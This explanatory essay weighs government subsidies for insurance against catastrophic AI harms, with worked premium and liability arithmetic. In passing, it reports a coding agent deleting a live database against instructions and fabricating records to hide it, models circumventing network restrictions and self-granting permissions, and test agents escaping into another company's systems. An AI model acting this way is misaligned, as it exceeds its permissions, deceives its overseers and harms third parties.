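# Government subsidies for insurance against catastrophic AI harms, and whether developers would buy the cover

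## What would be insured, and what would the government pay for?

Insurance against catastrophic AI harm would pay the victims of a disaster that an AI system caused or made possible, where the law holds the company that developed the system responsible. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's statute on such models. A disaster could cost far more than the developer owns. The developer would then be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm in full, and liability above its assets would give it no further reason to take care. One proposal is for the government to pay part of the price of insurance and take some of the money back later.

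### The parties

The developer pays an insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay certain losses. The insurer usually passes part of a large risk on to a reinsurer, a company such as Munich Re that insures other insurers.

Behind them stands the state, which has signed nothing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nevertheless describe government as society's insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise to stand aside after a disaster. (Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance. That deserves some weight when he and his colleagues argue for one.)

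Outsiders, such as the residents of a city that loses its power supply or the patients in an epidemic, have the most at stake. A business that buys access to a model can bargain with the developer over who bears which loss. Outsiders have no such contract, a point made in the comments on the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). They must rely on liability law for the protection that customers can get by contract.

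### From a wrong refund to a catastrophe

Most AI claims so far have been small. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Ordinary business insurance can cover many such losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI mishaps seen up to then. Errors-and-omissions policies cover bad information and faulty code, and general liability policies cover injuries and damaged property.

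Catastrophic AI harm means very large harm to third parties that an AI system causes or enables. Three scenarios recur in the literature, and the details given here are invented.

*A mass-casualty weapon.* A small group with little training uses a model as an expert tutor, produces a dangerous pathogen and releases it. The developer did not intend this, but its safeguards failed to prevent it. Trout and colleagues estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States. An outbreak one-hundredth as costly would cost over $100 billion.

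*The collapse of critical infrastructure.* Attackers could use a model to find unknown flaws in widely used software, then shut down electricity and payments across a region for weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could already find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave infrastructure operators early access so that they could repair their systems.

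In a *loss of control* scenario, an AI system pursues goals that its operators did not intend, spreads to computers they do not run, and does serious damage before anyone can stop it. Anthropic has disclosed milder forms of this behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company's admission that models had got round network restrictions and granted themselves permissions. Such episodes are evidence that the failure can happen, but little evidence of how often it would end in disaster. The worst outcome is human extinction, which nobody can insure because no one would be left to receive a payout. Trout argues that lesser disasters share causes with extinction, so precautions against them should also reduce the risk of extinction.

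The threshold for a "catastrophic" loss is a matter of convention. California's legislature set it at a single incident that contributes to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the statute as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Insurers use the word for losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues call losses above roughly $50 billion "societal-scale". They think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, with strain, but that governments must provide most of the capacity above that level. A subsidy for private policies is therefore relevant to losses that are too large for ordinary policies but well below the worst cases.

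Trout considers it almost certain that existing ordinary policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which make up much of the list above. These policies also cap the payout on each claim. Fifty lawsuits that arise from one underlying error count as one claim, so a single cap applies to all fifty together.

### Cover for legal responsibility

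The cover discussed here is mainly liability insurance, which pays what a company owes to others rather than its own losses, such as a burnt-out data centre. If someone who suffers harm sues the developer, and a court finds the developer responsible or the two sides settle, the insurer pays the damages, and usually the legal fees, up to an agreed maximum. The insurer owes nothing for harm that the developer doesn't have to pay for, however severe it is.

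A developer can easily owe nothing, because under a negligence rule victims must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. A developer that tested its model carefully might escape liability even if terrorists later used the model. Trout adds that courts would probably not hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because nobody could trace the damage to one company. Litigation is also slow. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that current liability law will not be enough, partly because most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than expert inquiries into what went wrong.

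Some scholars would therefore change the law before, or along with, the insurance. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend strict liability for some AI harms, under which the developer would pay whether or not it had been careless. Trout would go further for a narrow set of catastrophes and make the developer's liability strict, capped and exclusive, so that victims could sue nobody else in the supply chain. Both reforms matter to a subsidy because publicly funded liability cover protects victims only as far as the law lets them claim.

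### What a policy costs

An invented policy will carry the arithmetic from here on. A developer wants cover with a limit of $2 billion, the limit being the most that the insurer will pay. In any year there is a 1% chance of a disaster for which the developer owes at least that much, and a 99% chance of no claim at all. The insurer's expected loss is probability times payout:

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year.

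A premium of this size is called the fair premium. An insurer that charged it would, in the long run, pay out everything it took in and have nothing left for staff, capital or profit, so the insurer asks for $50 million. The extra $30 million is called the loading. The full price is 2.5% of the limit, which is within the 2% to 3% that Trout assumes in a rough calculation for American property and casualty insurance as a whole. But insurers in that market can base their prices on a long record of claims, which doesn't exist for catastrophic AI harm.

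The loading exceeds the expected loss largely because the insurer needs capital. It would take forty years of premiums to fund one full payout, and the disaster may come in the first year. Investors have to keep the difference available all that time, and they want a return on it. The loading also has to cover the possibility that the insurer has underestimated the risk. If the true chance of disaster is 3%, the fair premium is $60 million, and an insurer that charges $50 million is losing money without knowing it.

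An insurer of houses or cars has a fairly steady yearly bill because it sells thousands of unrelated policies. The bill for insuring frontier developers would be much less steady, because there are few of them and their losses may be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. If five developers each hold the invented policy and their disasters are unrelated, the insurer has roughly a 5% chance of paying in a given year, and it will almost always pay $2 billion when it does. If all five instead rely on the same flawed safeguard and fail together, the chance of paying falls to 1% and the bill rises to $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs about five times the capital to survive the second. Trout and colleagues see the same problem among businesses that use AI, because three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments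 and a defect in one would affect thousands of policyholders at once.

Insurance can also create moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with $2 billion of cover has less to lose from skipping a month of safety tests, and a higher limit makes skipping them more tempting. Insurers can limit this with a retention, the first part of any loss, which the developer (or sometimes the industry jointly) must bear. The invented policy has none, to keep the sums simple. Insurers can also require inspections and safety standards and charge riskier clients more, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains. Some advocates therefore hope that insurance would prevent disasters as well as pay for them, but this depends on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones.

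If an insurer cannot tell safer developers from riskier ones, the result is adverse selection. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster and another has 1.5%. Their fair premiums are $10 million and $30 million, but the insurer bases its price on the average, $20 million. The safer developer may see that it is being overcharged and drop out. The insurer is then left with the riskier one and has to raise its price.

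### Four ways for the state to help

With a *premium subsidy*, the state pays part of the developer's premium. If the state pays 60% of the $50 million premium, it pays $30 million and the developer pays $20 million. In this example the subsidy equals the loading, so the developer pays only the fair premium. Over a hundred average years, the developer would pay $2 billion in premiums, instead of $5 billion without the subsidy, and its insurer would pay out $2 billion on its behalf. The state pays its $30 million every year, whether or not a disaster happens, and owes nothing more under the policy when one does.

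*Free or cheap public reinsurance* reverses this timing. The state might promise to pay the upper $1 billion of the $2 billion limit and charge the insurer nothing. That would cost the treasury nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other year, an average of $10 million a year. The insurer would need capital for only half the loss, so it could charge less. Such a promise is one form of public backstop, a commitment to pay losses above a set level, with or without a charge. The American terrorism insurance programme set up after September 11, 2001 is an example. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

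A *legal cap on liability* involves no payment. The law limits what a developer can owe to, for instance, $2 billion. This makes the risk much easier to insure, since the invented policy would cover everything the developer could owe. But after a $100 billion disaster, the victims go without $98 billion unless the state makes up the difference. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, limits what the industry owes but requires it to pay a large sum first. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about $500 million and the nuclear companies jointly cover a further $13 billion or so before the government's layer begins. People in the United States disagree about whether AI developers should have any such shield. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports opponents' argument that exposure to liability is what makes developers manage their risks.

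The last kind is *rescue after the event*, when the state compensates the victims or bails out the developer without having promised to. Nobody pays for this protection in advance or has to meet safety conditions to get it. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful and less reason to buy insurance, which economists call charity hazard. Rescue is also the default if governments do nothing now, so taxpayers already carry some of this risk. A fair comparison would therefore be between a subsidy and this unpriced protection, rather than a world in which public money is never at stake.

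The proposal examined here is a premium subsidy with a partial clawback, meaning that the developer would repay part of the subsidy if it met a stated condition, such as reaching a certain level of profit. If it had to repay half, the developer would return $15 million of the year's $30 million subsidy.

All this assumes that developers are reluctant to buy, but some people in the trade say the large ones are not. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said in the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that they are willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers that much for such liabilities. He sells AI insurance and has reason to talk up demand. Still, Anthropic warned investors, in a filing quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry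 might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer will sell the $2 billion policy, offering the developer $30 million towards it achieves nothing unless the money also draws in a seller. If an insurer will sell it, it is unclear why the developer would need a subsidy to buy cover worth having, since it is one of the best-funded companies in the world, has its own lawyers and risk managers, and can judge what its models might do better than any official can.

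## How much cover do frontier developers have now?

The most concrete figure is for OpenAI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the policy, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The sum is 15% of the limit on the hypothetical $2 billion policy. The figure is a year old and comes without a price or a list of covered harms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the insurers would pay after an epidemic or a regional power failure.

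A stock market listing might have required OpenAI to disclose more. The company filed for one in June 2026, but confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since signalled that it won't go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic's filing became public in October 2026. The company told investors that its insurance might not cover all its liabilities, whether from misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. The National Law Review also quotes its warning that it may fail to get some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Anthropic wrote that insurers may lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover catastrophes. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* repeats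 a stronger version from the Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic could not obtain insurance for such an event, although the company's own wording is "may".

These warnings don't include a figure for Anthropic's cover. They come from the part of the filing where companies list whatever might go wrong, partly because shareholders can sue over a known risk they left out. Anthropic's list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, though CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, as saying that long lists are common. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its cover could fall short, but weaker evidence that it tried to buy more and failed.

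By October 2025 Anthropic had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. CSIS reports that the money came from the company's balance sheet. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, a summary of the Financial Times article, says only that Anthropic was using internal resources to help fund the settlement. Insurance against a mass-casualty event would not have covered a copyright claim, but a frontier developer could evidently agree to pay five times OpenAI's reported cover and keep operating.

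Both companies have considered using investors' money to pay future claims. One way to organise this is through a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures. The developer puts capital into the captive and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s, according to CSIS. If the captive buys reinsurance, outside money covers part of the risk. Without reinsurance, a developer that puts $500 million into a captive has set that sum aside for claims, which may help victims if the parent company fails, but the group as a whole can pay no more than before. A careless subsidy could be expensive, because a state that paid 60% of any premium would also pay 60% of the premium a developer pays to its own captive.

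Specialist AI insurers sell much smaller policies. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times. CSIS gives the same maximum for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and $25 million for Armilla, which has backing from two syndicates at Lloyd's of London. A buyer can combine policies into a "tower", in which one insurer pays the first $50 million of a loss, another pays the next $50 million, and so on. But a $2 billion tower would need forty policies of that size, and insurers would have to accept the same risk for each one. Such towers are common in older lines of insurance, and CSIS notes that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property cover.

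Insurers also designed most of these products for businesses that use AI. Munich Re and its client agree on an error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. AXA XL covers companies that build their own generative models, but for poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of European AI law rather than for disasters. Bloomberg Law describes some policy terms that would suit a frontier developer badly. Some policies cover only a named model in its declared use. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, and no developer can fully explain a frontier model.

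### Exclusions from ordinary policies

AI companies also hold the usual general liability and cyber policies, brokers told the Wall Street Journal. During 2026, insurers have been gaining the right to exclude AI from such policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect on January 1. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions during the year, and that state insurance commissioners approved over 80% of the requests. Bloomberg Law cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-year.

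These counts overstate how much cover has disappeared. An insurer may file the same exclusion in dozens of states, so 2,369 filings can come from far fewer companies. Filing also allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, one of the insurers that can now use the exclusions, said it adopts the standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to leave those that impose AI exclusions.

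Losing cover for AI could leave a frontier developer with almost no protection, while a retailer would lose protection against only one risk among many. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed to refuse any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would exclude nearly all claims from a company that sells only AI.

Most AI risk currently falls under "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it. Aon puts the share at more than 90%. A developer may therefore have more cover than its insurers meant to sell, at least until the policy comes up for renewal, or it may find out after a loss that it has less cover than it thought. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. A review that about 700 corporate security chiefs contributed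 to advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". CSIS explains that if the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what a rogue agent does.

### Why insurers hold back

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, published *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The report assessed generative AI against nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can take on a risk, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, had published in 1982. According to the Geneva Association's summary (2025), generative AI did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, which means that the buyer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. CSIS lists the same three in one passage but mistakenly replaces average loss with loss frequency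 in another.

The assessment concerns businesses that use generative AI. A frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe would presumably be even harder to insure, because the possible loss has no obvious upper limit.

Insurers normally work out an average loss from past claims. CSIS lists four recent AI cases to show how little past claims help here: about 800 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup after a fraud with faked video of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content, which is a stretch because the fraud and the copyright settlement have little in common with a chatbot's mistake. An insurer that sorted these losses properly would have about one example of each kind, which rather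 supports CSIS's wider point.

There have been no claims for catastrophes, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose five developers have each gone four years without a disaster, which makes twenty developer-years. If each developer's true chance of disaster is 1% a year, the probability of such a record is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The probability is 98% if the true chance is 0.1%, and still 54% if it is 3%. The clean record would not be surprising in any of these cases, yet the fair premium for the $2 billion policy would be $2 million at a 0.1% chance and $60 million at 3%.

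The risk changes from year to year, but this calculation assumes it is constant. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two years, and an insurer would learn little about the products at the end of that period from claims made at the start.

Counts of AI incidents do not fill the gap either. Martin Eling, who co-wrote the Geneva Association's report, compared four incident databases in a separate study and found yearly growth of 29.7% to 62.2%. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his caution that this growth partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI, and is not an estimate of insurers' losses.

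More data would not solve the problem of correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer that sold a developer the $2 billion policy might already be insuring hundreds of firms against failures of that developer's model, many of them through silent cover and perhaps without noticing. If the model failed, the insurer would have to pay the developer's claim and those firms' claims at about the same time.

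OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at twelve months of fees, so customers and their insurers bear much of the loss when a model fails them. The cap does not limit claims by third parties, which are the claims that catastrophe cover would have to pay.

Another obstacle is that developers know things insurers do not, such as how the safeguards performed in internal tests and which warnings managers overruled. Some precautions make this worse. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so insurers could not examine the model themselves. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that they were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". This looks like the easiest obstacle to remove, because a developer that badly wanted cover could let an insurer's engineers test its models in confidence. Insurers already base many of the smaller AI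 policies on simulated tests.

### Missing supply or weak demand?

Developers may hold little cover because nobody sells the large policies they want, or because they are unwilling to pay what such policies would cost, in which case insurers have little reason to develop them. The amount of cover in force would be much the same in either case.

In practice, weak demand and missing supply are hard to tell apart, because an insurer will usually cover a risk at some price. If the insurer asks $50 million for the $2 billion policy and the developer will pay at most $30 million, the problem looks like weak demand. But if the insurer is so unsure of the risk that it asks $400 million, the developer will say it cannot get cover. Most people would agree, although strictly speaking the developer has declined to pay the price. Anthropic's phrase "commercially reasonable terms, or at all" covers both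 situations. Supply is missing in the strict sense only when no premium would persuade an insurer to sell, for instance because a single claim could bankrupt it.

People who argue that demand is strong often cite a Geneva Association survey. In February 2025 the Association polled 600 people with influence over their companies' insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover against generative-AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

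This survey is poor evidence about frontier developers. The respondents worked for firms that use generative AI, most commonly to write internal reports and summaries. To qualify, they had to have bought or renewed insurance within the past three years, so the sample left out companies that go without. Their answers also didn't commit them to buying anything. An extra 10% on a $1 million premium is $100,000, whereas the hypothetical catastrophe policy costs $50 million a year. However, Jia and colleagues found that firms with high exposure or severe past failures wanted cover most, which they read as a possible sign of adverse selection. If the same is true of developers, those most eager to buy a catastrophe policy may also be the riskiest to insure.

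George Lewin-Smith's claim that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed therefore has to rest on other evidence. OpenAI's $300 million, the $50 million specialist limits and Kalinich's statement that insurers lack the capacity for frontier developers all support his view that this much cover is not available. Insurers do have capital for other AI risks. They are racing to insure AI data centres, which Aon calls the market's "biggest ever opportunity", but they offer very little cover for harm the models might cause.

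Demand at the price insurers would need is much harder to establish. Developers clearly have the money. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to its filing, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with that much money may also have a financial reason to go without insurance. Evidence that developers are willing to pay would have to come from what they do. A developer that had bought all the cover on offer at a steep price, and then asked for more, would clearly want more than insurers were supplying. Another good sign of demand would be a developer that had opened its models to insurers' engineers, or had tried to sell a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

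OpenAI may be unable to buy more cover, if $300 million really was the most Aon could find. Outsiders can't be sure without knowing the price. The interest in captive insurers doesn't settle the question, because companies form them both when cover is unavailable and when they think it costs too much.

Nearly everyone who describes the shortage, not only Lewin-Smith, would gain from some remedy for it. Aon and Marsh make money by arranging policies. Trout and colleagues include staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, conventional insurers and brokers, groups that promote AI verification, Anthropic and OpenAI. A group that promotes AI verification also sponsored the CSIS study, which recommends that governments license independent verifiers. Developers who hold little cover can more comfortably say that nobody will sell it to them than that they thought it was too expensive.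 Insurers who hope for a public backstop have no reason to play down the danger.

The firmest evidence is about the supply of cover, and it comes from what insurers have done, such as filing exclusions and advertising coverage limits. The evidence so far that developers would pay for billions of dollars of catastrophe cover comes mostly from people who want to sell it to them, though that doesn't make their claims false.

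### What a premium subsidy could buy

When the supply of cover is limited, a subsidy meant for developers can end up with insurers. Suppose that insurers will together provide no more than $300 million of cover for one developer. They charge $15 million a year, and the developer would pay up to $20 million rather than go without. If the state then offers to pay 60% of any premium, the developer will accept a premium of up to $50 million, because its 40% share would be $20 million. If insurers raise the premium that far, the state pays $30 million a year, the developer pays $5 million more than before, and the insurers collect an extra $35 million for the same $300 million of cover.

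That is the worst case, in which a higher price brings out no extra cover at all. More generally, the result depends on how strongly each side responds to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the amount of cover for each 1% change in price. For a small subsidy in a competitive market:

insurers' share of the subsidy = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply).

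Suppose insurers would offer 2% more cover if the price rose 10%, and developers would want 8% more if it fell 10%. The elasticities are then 0.2 for supply and 0.8 for demand, and insurers keep 80% of the subsidy through higher prices. A subsidy worth 10% of the price would raise the amount of cover by only 1.6%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because there are so few sales to study.

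A subsidy works better if insurers are staying away because of money. A higher premium can cover a larger loading, but it gives the insurer no information about whether a developer's safeguards work, and it cannot stop one faulty model from causing thousands of claims.

A lasting subsidy might still help indirectly. An insurer has to hire engineers and model disasters before it sells its first policy, and it would do so more readily if it could count on several years of business. Trout and colleagues describe a cold-start problem like this, in which many parts of the market, such as incident data, standards and pricing, are worth more once the others exist. A one-year grant would do little to solve this. The state could also subsidise only the part of a policy above, say, $300 million, to avoid paying for cover that is already on sale. Insurers would then have to offer more cover to receive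 the subsidy.

Other measures act directly on the supply of insurance. The cheapest of the CSIS proposals is a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the loss history they lack. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry built such things together. They do not expect this to provide adequate cover for mass-casualty weapons, infrastructure collapse or loss of control. They look to purpose-built institutions for those risks, possibly including catastrophe bonds, public backstops and a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. A premium subsidy could help developers pay their contributions to a mutual, but someone would have to set up the mutual first.

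## When is it rational for a developer not to insure?

Families pay more than their expected loss to insure their homes because losing a home would ruin them. Economists call this risk aversion, and it explains much less about why companies insure. Someone whose savings are split equally among 200 companies loses half a percent of them if one company fails. She has already spread her risk at almost no cost, so she gains nothing when a company pays an insurer to spread it again. A company with such shareholders should refuse to pay a loading, the part of the premium above the expected loss, unless insurance does something for it besides reducing risk.

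Companies still buy a lot of insurance. Commercial policies brought in 45.8% of insurers' net premiums in 2013, according to Seigfreid's *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, a synopsis of the 1982 article of the same name by Mayers and Smith. Mayers and Smith were the first to take up the puzzle, and they looked for reasons to insure that do not depend on shareholders' fear of risk.

### Why companies insure

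One reason to insure is the cost of going bankrupt. Lawyers and administrators take money that would otherwise go to creditors and owners, and a policy that makes bankruptcy less likely saves some of it. The policy is worth buying if the expected saving exceeds the loading. But Seigfreid cites evidence that bankruptcy costs rise less than in proportion to a company's size, so the argument is weaker for very large companies.

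Insurers also handle claims for their customers, and because they do it all the time, they usually do it better than a company that rarely faces one. Trout uses this division of labour to explain why large, diversified firms insure at all. This is a good reason to insure against frequent small claims, but a catastrophe policy might run for decades without a claim. Mayers and Smith also noted that an insurer's staff have little incentive to negotiate a good settlement once claims exceed the policy limit, because the insurer then pays the full limit anyway. Claims would normally exceed the limit after a real catastrophe.

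Contracts can also give a company a reason to insure. Lenders worry that a company will take more risks once it has their money, so bond agreements often require it to keep certain insurance. Owners worry that managers will put off useful spending until after they retire, and an insurer that inspects the company gives the owners some check on them. Tax is a smaller reason to insure, because a company can deduct its premiums every year but may not have enough profit to deduct a single huge loss in full.

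The argument that seems most relevant to AI developers comes from Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), who observe in *Risk Management* that money from outside investors often costs a company more than money it already has. A large loss can therefore use up the company's cash and then force it to give up good investments that it can no longer afford. Insurance lets the company keep making those investments by supplying cash when it is short.

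### Is the $2 billion policy worth $50 million a year?

On average, the developer gets back the $20 million fair premium through the 1% yearly chance of a payout. The $30 million loading has to pay for itself by averting indirect costs, such as abandoned investments:

0.01 × indirect costs averted > $30 million, so the payout must avert more than $3 billion of them.

In other words, each dollar of the payout must be worth at least $2.50 to the developer when it arrives.

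Suppose a developer with $2.5 billion in the bank and a half-built data centre faces a $2 billion claim. Paying it would stop construction, nobody would lend to the company in the middle of a scandal, and rivals would release better models in the meantime. The delay could easily cost more than $3 billion. But Anthropic, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, could pay the same claim and keep building. Even if it replaced the money by selling shares, at a cost of 20 cents per dollar raised, the indirect cost would be $400 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of that cost is worth $4 million a year, well below the $30 million loading.

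This calculation should include only the losses that a payout would prevent. A developer whose model had helped to start an epidemic might lose its customers and its best staff, and an insurance payout would not bring them back.

Cash is also valuable before a disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that developers are racing each other, so money diverted from computing power to safety helps their competitors. Spending on premiums has the same drawback. If a developer needs computing power so badly that a dollar today is worth $1.50 to it, a dollar after the disaster must be worth $3.75 to justify the policy. Costly outside finance is therefore a reason to insure only if the developer expects to be much shorter of cash after a disaster than it is now.

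On these figures, a very rich developer is right to turn the policy down, while a smaller one might be right to buy it. A $30 million subsidy would make the policy worth buying for the rich developer, since any indirect benefit would then be enough to justify it. But the victims of a $2 billion disaster would gain little, because a company with $132 billion could have paid them itself.

### Losses larger than the company

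A developer has less reason to insure against harm that exceeds its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person can lose only $30,000. With full insurance, seven-tenths of the premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral person in this position, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, buys no cover even at the fair premium.

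Take an invented developer that would be worth A = $50 billion to its shareholders in a year without a disaster. It has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a disaster with liability of L = $500 billion. (For comparison, Friedman cites an estimate of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina.) The expected harm is

0.002 × $500 billion = $1 billion a year.

But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their $50 billion. Their expected loss is

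0.002 × $50 billion = $100 million a year.

The other $900 million falls on the victims, or on whoever compensates them.

Suppose the developer buys $100 billion of cover. After the disaster, the insurer pays $100 billion and the victims are still owed $400 billion, so they take everything the developer has. The shareholders lose $50 billion, as they would have without the policy. Any cover up to $450 billion likewise pays victims but saves the shareholders nothing. Only the last $50 billion of cover protects the shareholders' money, and they cannot buy that part without the rest. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) suggests that limited liability in bankruptcy also explains why insurance policies have upper limits.

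How large would a subsidy have to be? Suppose insurers charge m times the fair premium, and the state pays a share s of the price. For full cover the developer pays (1 − s) × m × 0.002 × L, and its shareholders save 0.002 × A. They agree to buy only if the saving is at least as large as the payment. The 0.002 appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

s ≥ 1 − A/(mL).

At the fair premium (m = 1), the state must pay at least 90% of the premium. Insurers charge 2.5 times the fair premium for the $2 billion policy, so there the state must pay 96%. That premium would be $2.5 billion a year, of which the state would pay $2.4 billion and the developer $100 million. A developer with a lower chance of disaster would need the same percentage subsidy, because its premium and its shareholders' expected loss would fall by the same proportion.

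The required share depends heavily on how much the shareholders have to lose:

| Shareholders' stake (A) | Smallest subsidy share at the fair premium | At 2.5 times the fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 90% | 96% |
| $100 billion | 80% | 92% |
| $250 billion | 50% | 80% |
| $500 billion | 0% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the developer can pay for the whole disaster, so it no longer benefits from leaving victims uncompensated. The state only has to offset the loading.

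No private insurer could sell $500 billion of cover. Trout and colleagues expect the industry to bear at most about the low tens of billions. If this disaster were the only danger the developer faced, a policy of that size would save its shareholders nothing, so they would not pay for it.

A judgment-proof developer also has less incentive to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of disaster to 0.1%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But under strict liability it saves the developer's shareholders only $50 million, so they are better off without it.

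Full insurance could correct this or make it worse. If the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution, it will cut the premium by at least $500 million for a developer that does. If it cannot, moral hazard gives the developer even less reason to take the precaution, because its own $50 billion is no longer at stake. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $200 million of assets may spend less on inspections and staff training at its nuclear plant once the law makes it buy $1 billion of cover.

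### Changing the assumptions

The 90% figure is based on the assumptions that the owners are risk-neutral, that a disaster can be only one size, and that nobody else presses the developer to insure.

Some owners are not diversified. A founder may have most of her wealth in the company, and managers have their careers in it. Suppose the people in control value wealth by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good. They would pay about $200 million a year for full cover instead of $100 million, and the subsidy needed at the fair premium would fall from 90% to about 80%. Without a subsidy, they would insure only if the company were worth at least roughly $250 billion, half the possible loss. Shavell shows that risk-averse owners generally have a threshold like this, and that the threshold is higher when insurers cannot observe precautions.

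The $50 billion may overstate what insurance would save the shareholders. If $30 billion of it is the value of a reputation that the disaster would destroy anyway, full cover saves them only $20 billion, and the subsidy has to rise to 96% even at the fair premium. A wealthy parent company might also put its AI business in a subsidiary that owns little. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that companies can shield assets from liability in such ways. Google and Meta are large enough that the judgment-proof argument looks weak for many disasters, if courts can reach the parent company's assets.

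Allowing for disasters of different sizes reduces the required subsidy most. Suppose the developer also has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss, which it could survive, and an insurer offers cover with a $20 billion limit. The policy pays out in either disaster, so its fair premium is 1.2% of $20 billion, or $240 million a year. The shareholders benefit only in the smaller disaster, so the policy is worth $200 million a year to them. They would need a subsidy covering 17% of the premium if they were charged the fair price, or 67% if they were charged 2.5 times as much.

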